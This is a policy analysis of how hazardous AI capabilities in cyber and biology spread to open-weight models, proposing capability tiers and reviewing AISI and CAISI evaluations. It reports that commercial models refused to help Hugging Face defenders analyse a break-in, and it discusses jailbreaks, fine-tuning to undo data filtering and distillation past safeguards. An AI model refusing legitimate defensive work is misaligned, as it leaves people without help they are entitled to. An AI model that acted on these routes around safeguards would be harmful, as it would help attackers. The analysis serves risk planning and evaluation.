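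Epoch found some evidence for the contingent world, but does not consider it very strong. After removing the general component from its benchmark data, Epoch found a smaller component of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were relatively better at office work and computer use, and relatively worse at video, visual puzzles and the hardest maths. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch linked the pattern to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, in which a model works through programming tasks on its own. Claude models were not exceptional at advanced maths, where Anthropic had not made a similar investment.

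If training a model to code also improves its hacking skills but not its biology skills, a developer that concentrates on code will catch up in cyber capabilities before it catches up in biology. Some evidence supports both parts of this condition. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* reports that the AI Security Institute considered Mythos Preview's cyber skills a probable by-product of general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that an open model built for programming scored no higher than similarly capable open models on chemical and biological tests. One of those models, Qwen3-Coder, was also built for programming, which weakens this evidence.

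A general improvement can also push a model past the threshold for one hazard but not the others. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports marked improvements across the board, including higher scores on every biological and chemical benchmark that Google ran, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold only in cyber. Cyber ability may not have grown faster than the others, since Google may have set that threshold lower. Even so, a planner who uses absolute tiers cannot assume that one date applies to every hazard.

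### Removing hazardous data before training

A developer can lengthen the lag for one hazard by keeping the relevant material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. They built a list of technical terms from 24,453 papers on hazard-related biology. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase.

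| Test | Unfiltered model | Strongly filtered model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 25% |
| Hazardous biology, each answer rated separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | about 25% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.05% | 55.53% | varies |

The filtered model did no better than chance when it could not compare the answers with one another, but it scored only half a percentage point lower than the unfiltered model on the four general benchmarks. The two models would have scored almost the same on an index based on those benchmarks.

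Filtering the training data of an open-weight model is useful only if attackers cannot easily undo its effects. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas an attacker can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, so the need for computing power would not hold back a determined attacker for long. O'Brien and colleagues thought good data might be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make, which could stop an individual but which a government could easily afford.

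Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models performed well when given a passage containing the answer. None of the defences tested withstood further training combined with such passages. The models were also small, so the experiment does not show how well filtering would work on a model near the frontier.

The effect on the lag depends on who filters. If only open-weight developers filter, the biological lag grows while the general lag stays the same. If only the leading closed developers filter, an open-weight model could match theirs in hazardous biology while still trailing in everything else. A scenario writer therefore cannot assume that filtering always delays the spread of a capability. O'Brien and colleagues noted that some frontier developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had said precisely what they removed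 or how well it worked.

Filtering training data probably suits biology better than cyber. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that it works for precise knowledge that a model can learn only from a small share of its training documents. Much hazardous biology is like this, because a model that has never seen the result of an experiment cannot easily work it out. Hacking relies more on skills that programmers use every day, such as reading code, finding errors and operating a command line. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes many cyber capabilities as inherently dual-use. A filter that removed everything useful for hacking would probably ruin the model's ability to program, and few developers would accept that. O'Brien and colleagues did not test a cyber filter, so this comparison is an inference.

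### Distillation from models with safeguards

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It lets a developer that is behind copy abilities that would be expensive to develop from scratch, but only if they appear in the outputs it can collect. If the leading model's safeguards block requests for help with cyberattacks, the developer's training data will contain few examples of that help. Its model could then catch up in general ability and still be weak at hacking.

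The Decoder suggested that distillation from a safeguarded model may explain why Kimi K3 did much worse on offensive cyber tests than expected from its general scores. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. If he is right, Fable's outputs would have taught Kimi K3 little about exploits, because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for offensive cyber work. Evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison, so the tests measured abilities that ordinary customers could hardly have copied.

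This remains a hypothesis. It holds only if the accusation is true and distillation supplied a large part of Kimi K3's ability. The same shortfall would appear if Moonshot had spent less on cyber training than its American rivals, or had tuned the model to public general benchmarks. The evidence from biology is no clearer. Kimi K3's accuracy fell by 14.8 points on the enabling questions in *FUSE*, which looks like another gap left by blocked outputs, but accuracy fell the most for Claude 3 Haiku, one of Anthropic's own models.

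The open-weight model GLM-5.2 does not appear to have such a shortfall. The non-profit SaferAI found that it was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biological tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. However, SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark for Claude because Claude refused so often.

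If the hypothesis is right, part of the hazard lag depends on how well the leading developers' safeguards work, because a follower that got past them could collect the missing examples. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A planner who expects distillation to keep open-weight models weak at hacking is therefore assuming that the safeguards on closed models will keep working.

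### Attacks in which every step must succeed

Evaluators test whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a cyber range, a simulated computer network. The attack on The Last Ones, a range used by the AI Security Institute, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. If a model completes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes the attack with probability p³².

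| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Success on a long attack can go from rare to routine after a modest improvement in the underlying skills, because every step has to succeed. In an attack of about 32 steps, a model needs to be nearly 98% reliable at each step to have an even chance of finishing. A model that is 98% reliable at each step would complete the attack about 15 times as often as one that is 90% reliable, though the two would look similar on a test of single steps.

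This does not by itself lengthen the lag in months. Once the weaker model also reaches 98% per step, it completes the attack 52% of the time, so its lag on the attack is the same as its lag on the steps. The lag grows when the weaker model's skills are uneven. Suppose one model completes every step with 97% reliability, and another always completes 31 of the steps but completes the remaining one only 4% of the time. Both average 97% per step, but the even model completes the attack 38% of the time and the uneven one 4%. Strength at most steps can offset one weak step in the average but not in the attack, which requires every step to succeed. A weaker model that has caught up on average can therefore remain unable to complete the attack until it masters one skill, such as writing exploits.

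The test results are consistent with this. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the AI Security Institute estimates open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten. The institute found a larger gap on its cyber ranges than on narrow cyber tasks, but considered this weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

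The assumption of independence leaves out several things, some of which make the attack easier than the table suggests:

- An agent that notices a failure can try again. One independent retry raises the reliability of a step from 90% to 99%, and the chance of completing the attack from 3% to 72%.
- Failures may cluster in certain runs. If 90% of runs go perfectly and the rest fail at every step, each step still has a 90% success rate, but so does the whole attack.
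- The attacker may find a shorter route, do the hardest step by hand, or get what they want halfway through.

Other omissions make it harder. A model that lacks a skill will fail at the same step however often it retries. Later steps may also be less reliable than earlier ones, because the model has lost track of its plan or defenders have noticed the intrusion. Defenders cannot notice an intrusion on The Last Ones, which has no active defence.

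The AI Security Institute cannot tell from the record of a run alone whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for one step or because it could not sustain a long plan. The cause would affect how soon the capability spreads. A human expert or targeted training could quickly supply a single missing skill, but a follower with weak planning would probably have to wait for its next general improvement.

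## Writing tiers for a dangerous capability

If a general score cannot date the arrival of a hazard, a planner has to write tiers for the hazard itself. This takes six decisions, in this order:

1. Name the harm.
2. Name the actor who might cause it.
3. Name the task that a model must do or help with.
4. Choose the test result that counts as proof, including a success rate.
5. State the access condition, meaning how the actor gets to use the model and at what cost.
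6. Set the rule for moving up a level.

Twelve AI companies have already made some of these decisions in their frontier safety frameworks, which name capability thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers.

### Developers' thresholds as raw material

The table paraphrases some of these thresholds. OpenAI's thresholds come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, listed the other cyber thresholds in January 2026, and Anthropic and Meta have since revised their frameworks. The actors in Anthropic's two chemical and biological thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, come from the survey in Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). A zero-day is a software flaw that defenders do not yet know about.

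| Threshold | Actor | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Give meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert, or nobody | Enable a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production cycle without people |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Help with known weapons |
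| Anthropic CB-2 | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | Help with novel weapons |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Not stated | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Not stated | Find and exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems, or carry out novel attacks given only a goal |
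| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Not stated | Give enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Amazon, cyber | A moderately skilled person | Help discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Not stated | Take over a company-sized network protected by best practice |

Suppose a model can take over a fully patched company network by itself, using badly configured services, but cannot find new software vulnerabilities. It crosses Meta's threshold, and probably OpenAI's High threshold too if the network counts as reasonably hardened. It does not cross Amazon's, which requires new vulnerabilities. Placing it on Google DeepMind's scale of "critical capability levels" would require first estimating how much extra harm to expect.

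The biological thresholds describe the actor differently. OpenAI and Anthropic define a novice by education, whereas Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors", which partly depends on money. The two definitions would classify a biology graduate with no savings and a rich person with no training differently. The AI Security Institute grades its cyber tasks by the human skill they require. These grades show how hard a task is, but not who can obtain a model that performs it.

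The larger problem for a scenario writer is that developers wrote their thresholds to trigger their own safeguards. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High, and halts development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. Both rules apply to OpenAI's own models, whether or not anyone else has a comparable one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in September 2026 Astra became the first model the company designated Critical in cyber, which is evidence about the frontier but not about how widely the capability has spread.

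A company also has good reason to apply a label early. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI was preparing as though each new model could reach High in cyber. Preparing early is sensible for safeguards, but a tier based on such labels could start too soon. Outsiders would also struggle to apply the threshold to another developer's model, because OpenAI's framework gives no details of the capability tests (ailabwatch, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*).

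Developers can also change the labels without any change in the models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework. A scenario writer who uses a developer's threshold should therefore copy its wording and date into the tier, not just its label.

### The harm, the actor and the task

OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability only if five conditions hold: the capability could plausibly lead to harm, tests can measure it, the harm would be severe, nobody could cause that harm with the tools of 2021, and the harm's effects are immediate or irreversible.

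A high bar keeps the number of tiers small and focuses attention on the worst cases. But a regulator of water companies has to prepare for a single city losing its supply, which might fall far below OpenAI's bar. The regulator can lower the bar and still use most of the conditions. The condition about 2021 is especially useful, because if people can already cause the harm without AI, the spread of models may change little. The condition that harm be immediate or irreversible is more open to dispute, since Meta had a threshold for large-scale fraud in January 2026 even though such fraud does its damage gradually.

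The writer also has to decide whether the harm is one large event or many small ones. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as an open question in cyber, where a model might help a single attacker carry out one enormous attack or help so many novices that defenders cannot keep up. The likely actor is a capable group for an attack that disables a regional power grid, and a large number of beginners for a tenfold increase in ransomware.

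Zhang found that most developers describe actors loosely, with unexplained labels such as "well-resourced". The company Magic gave one of the more precise descriptions, a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published no such descriptions, although their releases matter most for diffusion.

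Zhang proposes describing an actor by six attributes, each divided into tiers: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A scenario writer can combine these tiers into four classes:

| Class | Knowledge of the field | Skill with AI | People | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Knows the concepts and can follow a protocol | Uses existing chat interfaces | One | Under $1,000 | Up to a month |
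| Skilled individual | Can do the work and fix problems alone | Runs models and builds tools around them | One | Up to $50,000 | Up to six months |
| Funded group | Includes practising experts | Can retrain a model's weights | 12 to 30, with defined roles | Up to $10 million | More than six months |
| State | Includes leading experts | Can develop new methods | More than 100 | More than $10 million | More than six months |

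The boundaries between classes are a matter of choice. The RAND Corporation, for example, describes a "professional opportunistic" attacker as one person with a few weeks and up to $10,000, who would count as a skilled individual here. Some actors will not fit any class. Zhang notes that a small extremist cell might have little money but plenty of knowledge and time. A tier's definition should therefore include the actor's attributes as well as the name of the class.

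Novices are the usual choice because there are many of them and a model can supply most of what they lack. The Frontier Model Forum found that company frameworks focus on low-skilled actors and generally do not discuss how the most skilled hacking groups might use AI. Those groups may gain less from a model, but they could do the most damage with it. A diffusion variable will probably be most informative for novices and funded groups, because states can often develop or steal what they need and so depend less on what others release.

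A tier should next specify the task by naming both the action and the target, because "can discover vulnerabilities" covers too many tasks of very different difficulty. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* separates a cyber capability, such as reconnaissance, from the domain in which someone applies it. Reconnaissance before an attack relies on public information about the target, while reconnaissance inside a network means working out its structure from files and traffic. Finding a flaw in a website whose code the attacker cannot see also differs from finding one in known software on an office computer.

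Irregular lists only skills specific to cybersecurity and deliberately leaves out general coding, planning and coordination. Its list is useful for diagnosing why a model fails. A whole attack is a better basis for a tier because it also tests planning, which Irregular says commonly limits AI systems.

The task can be something the model does alone or something it helps a person do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, company cyber thresholds typically include both significant help for people with limited expertise and whole attacks without human intervention. Autonomous tasks are easier to test because evaluators need no human participants, and a novice can use a model that does the whole job alone to get that job done. In biology, however, someone usually has to do the laboratory work, so helping a person do it is the natural task.

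### The result and its success rate

Many thresholds depend on an undefined word. The Frontier Model Forum points to "significant", "meaningful" and "material" uplift, so each developer has to decide how much uplift is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

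Other thresholds are precise about the harm but describe something no test can show. To check OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold directly, an evaluator would have to break into many hardened critical systems. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, which evaluators can only forecast. Nobody should create a new pathogen to find out whether a model can help make one. In each case the evaluator has to use a proxy, such as a simulated network or a harmless organism. The tier should name the proxy so that readers can judge how strong the evidence is.

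The success rate should reflect how often the actor can try. Zhang asks whether it is more realistic to count success in any of five attempts or in any of a hundred. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 5%, the chance of at least one success is 23% in five attempts and over 99% in a hundred. An attacker scanning thousands of forgotten servers can fail on most of them and still succeed, so the relevant measure is success within a fixed budget. If a failed attempt alerts defenders or uses up weeks of laboratory work, the success rate per attempt matters more. The formula overstates the benefit of retrying when every attempt fails for the same reason.

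Tests of uplift also need a baseline. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, whereas Amazon's is other publicly available research or tools, which improve over time. Suppose novices succeed at a task 10% of the time without AI, and three successive models raise this to 20%, 30% and 40%. Each model adds only 10 points to what was available before it, but the third adds 30 points to the original baseline. If the tier required 25 points of uplift, models that improved in such small steps would never reach it under the moving baseline, however capable the novices became.

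An absolute tier therefore needs a fixed baseline, even though that baseline gets harder to maintain as AI becomes part of ordinary search engines. A moving baseline instead measures how much one more release would add. A related problem is that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards slip across the industry.

A threshold can also become obsolete soon after someone writes it. Axios reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. If a scenario set had put a boundary at 50% on that exercise, frontier models would have crossed it within three months. A boundary at 80% would not have lasted much longer. It is better to add harder kinds of task, such as attacking a whole network instead of solving a single puzzle, and to include at least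 one level well beyond what widely available models have shown.

### The access condition

"Anyone can download it" is the easiest access condition to put a date on, because developers announce when they publish weights. This access is also permanent. But someone who can download a model may not be able to use it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for Kimi K3. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model needs only one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A novice who can only use chat interfaces would need someone else to host either model.

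A condition based on downloads alone also misses people who get past the safeguards of a closed model. The condition "reachable despite safeguards" covers them, but it is harder to check and can stop being true when the developer fixes the weakness. Safeguards on open weights matter too, although users can remove them. Commey assumes that sophisticated actors will do so, but that the default refusals still deter some casual misuse.

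An affordability condition makes a tier depend on the actor's budget. Commey cites AI Security Institute estimates that one long attempt on a cyber range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A novice with $1,000 could pay for 11 attempts at the highest of these prices and 840 at the lowest. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the novice would have a 43% chance of succeeding at least once in 11 attempts, and would almost certainly do so in 840. Against a poorly defended target, a cheap model can therefore be more dangerous than an expensive model that is more reliable. These estimates use advertised prices and leave out labour and the cost of gaining access to a target.

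The most useful condition is probably that a member of the named class can get the model to perform the task, by any route, within the class's budget and time. The writer can then record separately whether the route was a download, a jailbreak or a theft.

Safeguards belong in this condition, not in the capability test. Developers often have to assess capability and safeguards together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company judges whether its combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. That is the right question for a release decision, but the answer doesn't apply to a copy that someone else controls. A dangerous model behind strong safeguards and a weak model with none might both pass, but only the dangerous one would become a threat if someone stole its weights. Stelling and colleagues separate indicators of risk from indicators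 of how well the controls work. Tiers can keep the same separation if evaluators test capability with safeguards switched off and then ask who can use the model in that state.

### Three dates that are easy to confuse

Commey models the decision to withhold or publish a dangerous model and distinguishes three delays that a single lag figure can conflate: the time until someone releases a comparable model, until a given actor obtains an adequate substitute, and until somebody deploys an attack or a defence. To be adequate, a substitute has to match the specific capability. A model might replace another for finding vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion or getting repairs installed.

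An invented timeline shows how far apart the dates can be:

| Event | Date | Months after the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model first completes the network attack | January 2027 | 0 |
| A criminal group steals a model that can do it | March 2027 | 2 |
| A developer releases a comparable open-weight model, which needs 64 accelerators | June 2027 | 5 |
| A smaller version makes the attack affordable for novices | November 2027 | 10 |
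| Someone carries out the attack on a water company | February 2028 | 13 |
| Most water companies finish their repairs | May 2028 | 16 |

The lag between models would be five months. The lag for the criminal group would be two months, because it got a substitute through theft before any comparable release, and the lag for novices would be ten months. Estimates that compare open-weight with closed models, including the AI Security Institute's for cyber, measure only the time to a comparable release. Commey concludes that such figures do not establish how long an actor takes to get a substitute. A diffusion tier should use the date when the named class of actors can use the capability, with the release date as a proxy where nothing better exists.

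The deployment date matters for a different reason: it shows whether the warning was long enough. In Commey's model, a developer gives selected defenders early access for a period τ and then publishes the weights. Defenders finish deploying protection at an average rate of μ per year, and sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of λ per year. The chance that protection is in place before both the substitute and the public release is:

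P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers need three months (λ = 4), a one-year head start protects the defenders only 11% of the time. Even an unlimited head start would leave this at about 11%, because the attackers would usually obtain a substitute first. With the baseline values in Commey's model (μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95), a one-year head start protects the defenders about 70% of the time. Commey chose those values for illustration, so the contrast matters more than the exact percentages.

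In the model, each actor obtains a substitute independently and at a constant rate. Real diffusion is less regular. One theft might supply only one group, while an open release can give many actors a substitute on the same day.

Defenders can also have worse access than attackers. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in in July 2026, the commercial models it first tried refused to analyse the attacker's commands. The company finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A scenario set meant to show the balance between attack and defence should therefore record defenders' access as a separate class.

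### The rule for moving up

A class should be at the highest level where it meets that level's condition and the conditions for all lower levels. The Frontier Model Forum recommends basing decisions on several evaluations, since a single result is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold. A practical rule could require two different tests, at least one of them run by someone other than the developer. Independent testing takes time, so the tier should date from when the class gained access, not when the results appeared.

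The rule also has to cover inconclusive evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had them. The capability would date from August under a precautionary rule and from September under a rule that requires proof.

The gap was short in this case, but it could become much longer. Zhang reports that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, and expected clear rule-outs to become harder. Inadequate tests might raise a class's tier if "cannot rule out" were enough to move it up, or keep the tier low if only proof counted. It is safer to record both levels, for example "level 2 shown, level 3 not ruled out", and let the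 users of the scenarios decide which to plan for.

General measures can help decide which models to test. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using training compute as a first filter and then comparing the model with a reference model. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to set common thresholds based on several evaluations, including perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would concern whether developers can monitor a model reliably, which is a different problem from misuse. A general measure is a good filter because it is easy to apply to every model, but a poor result should not exempt a model from testing if someone has trained it for hacking.

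A class can also move down if its only route was a weakness in a hosted model that the developer has since fixed, but it cannot lose access to weights already on its own computers. If the writer changes the wording of a level, she should reassess earlier models under the new wording, or the effect of the rewording will be mistaken for diffusion.

### A cyber ladder with five levels

A ladder is easiest to read if only one thing changes from one level to the next. If one level were "a state can find zero-days" and another "a novice can take over a small network", it would be unclear which was higher. In the ladders here, only the task changes between levels. The writer fills in each ladder separately for novices, skilled individuals, funded groups and states, using the access condition above.

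| Level | What a member of the class can have a model do | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Explain techniques, or speed up work the user could already do | No higher level shown |
| C1 | Exploit a known flaw in a single unpatched system | Success in half of attempts on unpublished test systems |
| C2 | Take over a small, poorly defended network, from first entry to full control | Success in half of attempts on each of two unfamiliar cyber ranges |
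| C3 | Take over a company-sized network that is fully patched, requires two-factor login and has active defenders | Success in half of attempts on each of two such ranges |
| C4 | Find zero-days in widely used, well-protected software and use them to take over such a network | The C3 result, using zero-days that independent experts have confirmed |

From C1 upwards, the model must work without guidance once it has a target and a goal. The ladder understates what skilled people can do with the model, because they can take over where it gets stuck. Avoiding this would require trials with human attackers for every class, which few evaluators could afford. The 50% success rate is a compromise. It is too strict for attackers who can easily try thousands of targets and too lenient for those who get only one chance, so the writer should adjust it to the chosen harm.

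C3 includes active defenders because cyber ranges without them can make an attack look easier than it is. It also names the protections instead of using the phrase "best practice", which the Frontier Model Forum says has no agreed meaning in these thresholds. The list of protections will need a date, because protection that is strong today may be ordinary in a few years.

The hardest choice is where to place zero-day discovery on the ladder. Nearly every company treats it as a major threshold, but a model might find zero-days before it can complete a long attack. The model would then be rated C2 or below, even though a skilled attacker could use its discoveries immediately. The writer should record zero-day discovery in a separate note beside the level. Meta's January 2026 thresholds likewise separated taking over a network from discovering zero-days.

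C4 resembles OpenAI's Critical threshold, which Astra has reached by the company's own assessment. The frontier may already be near the top of the ladder, but the ladder can still show how far each class is behind the frontier. Once two classes reach C4, the writer should add a fifth step above it without changing the existing definitions.

### A biological ladder with four levels

The biological ladder measures uplift, so each level above B0 compares how people in the same class perform with the model and with only the baseline tools. "Clearly better" means that people with the model succeed at least twice as often or fail at most half as often. The second criterion is necessary for experts because someone who already succeeds 60% of the time cannot double that rate, but can halve their failure rate by reaching 80%.

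| Level | What a model helps a member of the class do | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| B0 | Nothing beyond what the baseline tools allow | No higher level shown |
| B1 | Plan work and solve practical laboratory problems on paper | Clearly better results on unpublished questions |
| B2 | Carry out the laboratory work needed for a known biological threat | Clearly better results in a hands-on trial with harmless stand-ins, and success in at least one attempt in ten |
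| B3 | Develop a threat more dangerous than known ones | Clearly better results on harmless design problems of similar difficulty, as judged by independent experts |

The step from B1 to B2 matters because much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and cannot get it all from written instructions. According to research that Zhang cites, a lack of this skill is a binding constraint on weapons programmes. A strong result on a written test therefore does not prove B2, however hard the questions are.

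B2 also has a minimum success rate because doubling a very small chance barely helps any one novice. If a model raises novices' success from 1% to 2%, 98 in 100 still fail. But if a thousand novices tried, ten more would succeed. A writer concerned mainly with how many people might try should lower or remove the minimum.

B2 and B3 follow the distinction between known and novel weapons in OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds. B3 will be the hardest level to establish, because success on a harmless design problem does not prove that the same person could produce a working weapon. Evaluators will often be able to say only that they cannot rule B3 out.

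OpenAI's Critical threshold also covers a model that uses laboratory equipment to complete the whole process without people. The ladder has no separate level for this, because automation is another way of doing the work in B2 or B3. But a novice with no practical skill could reach B2 if an automated laboratory accepted the order, so the access condition has to cover the equipment as well as the model.

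## Applying cyber tiers to released models

To place models on the cyber ladder, a planner needs test results whose difficulty can be compared with the ladder's levels. Most such results for open-weight models date from July 2026 or later. The main ones come from two government bodies, the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and CAISI in the United States. They run each model with agent software and plenty of computing power, so the results are good evidence of what a skilled individual could do with the model, but weaker evidence of what a novice could do through a chat window.

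### Short tasks and a whole network

AISI tested the same open-weight models on both short tasks and complete attacks in July 2026 and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The 70 short tasks are graded by the experience a person would need to complete them. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

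The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. At all four grades of difficulty, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The test of a complete attack used The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range with about 20 machines on four connected networks. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

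The lag of four to seven months that AISI reports therefore reflects differences between tasks, not a margin of error. GLM-5.2 lags by four months on short tasks and by nearly seven on a network. To date level C1 of the ladder (exploiting a known flaw in one unpatched system), a planner should use the four-month lag. The lag of nearly seven months is more relevant to C2 (taking over a small and poorly defended network).

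Both figures are shorter than the six to ten months AISI measured for most of 2025. But GLM-5.2 matched models from February 2026 or earlier, before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had measured. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight developers will repeat those jumps.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at about the same time and also found a four-month lag in cyber. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6, and its overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. That makes the general lag six months, so GLM-5.2 was more capable in cyber than its general score suggested.

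The cyber estimate rests largely on two benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21% | 41% | 57% |
| CTF-Archive | 39% | 71% | 66% |

ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs code from web pages. The model receives the flawed software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches. The highest milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. The two closed models rank in opposite order on the two benchmarks, so which one is at the frontier depends on the test.

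### One complete attack in ten

Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI's joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives it 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI alone had measured 21% for GLM-5.2 earlier the same month, so differences of a few points deserve little weight. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on 20 on average.

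No successes in 41 attempts doesn't prove the ability is absent. If the flaws were equally hard, a model with a true success rate of 7% would fail all 41 about one time in twenty. But the gap from the leaders' 49% is far too large to be due to chance.

On The Last Ones range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gives it access to the network.

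C2 requires success in half of attempts, and ten runs are too few to apply that rule with confidence. Kimi K3 succeeded in one run of ten, which gives a 95% interval for its true success rate of below 1% to 45%, so it falls short even at the top of that range. The leaders succeeded in six of ten, which gives an interval of 26% to 88%, so their results do not clearly pass.

The required success rate also determines when a model reaches a tier. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July. The lag was under four months if the tier requires a single completion, but Kimi K3 had not reached the tier if it requires completing half of the runs.

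The looser rule suits an unmonitored network, where an attacker who makes seven independent runs, each with a 10% chance of success, is more likely than not to succeed at least once.

### Rival assessments of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai also published a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can crash software by triggering a known flaw. The score is of little use for showing when models reached a tier, because Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated.

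CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. It rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber so far and put it around four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

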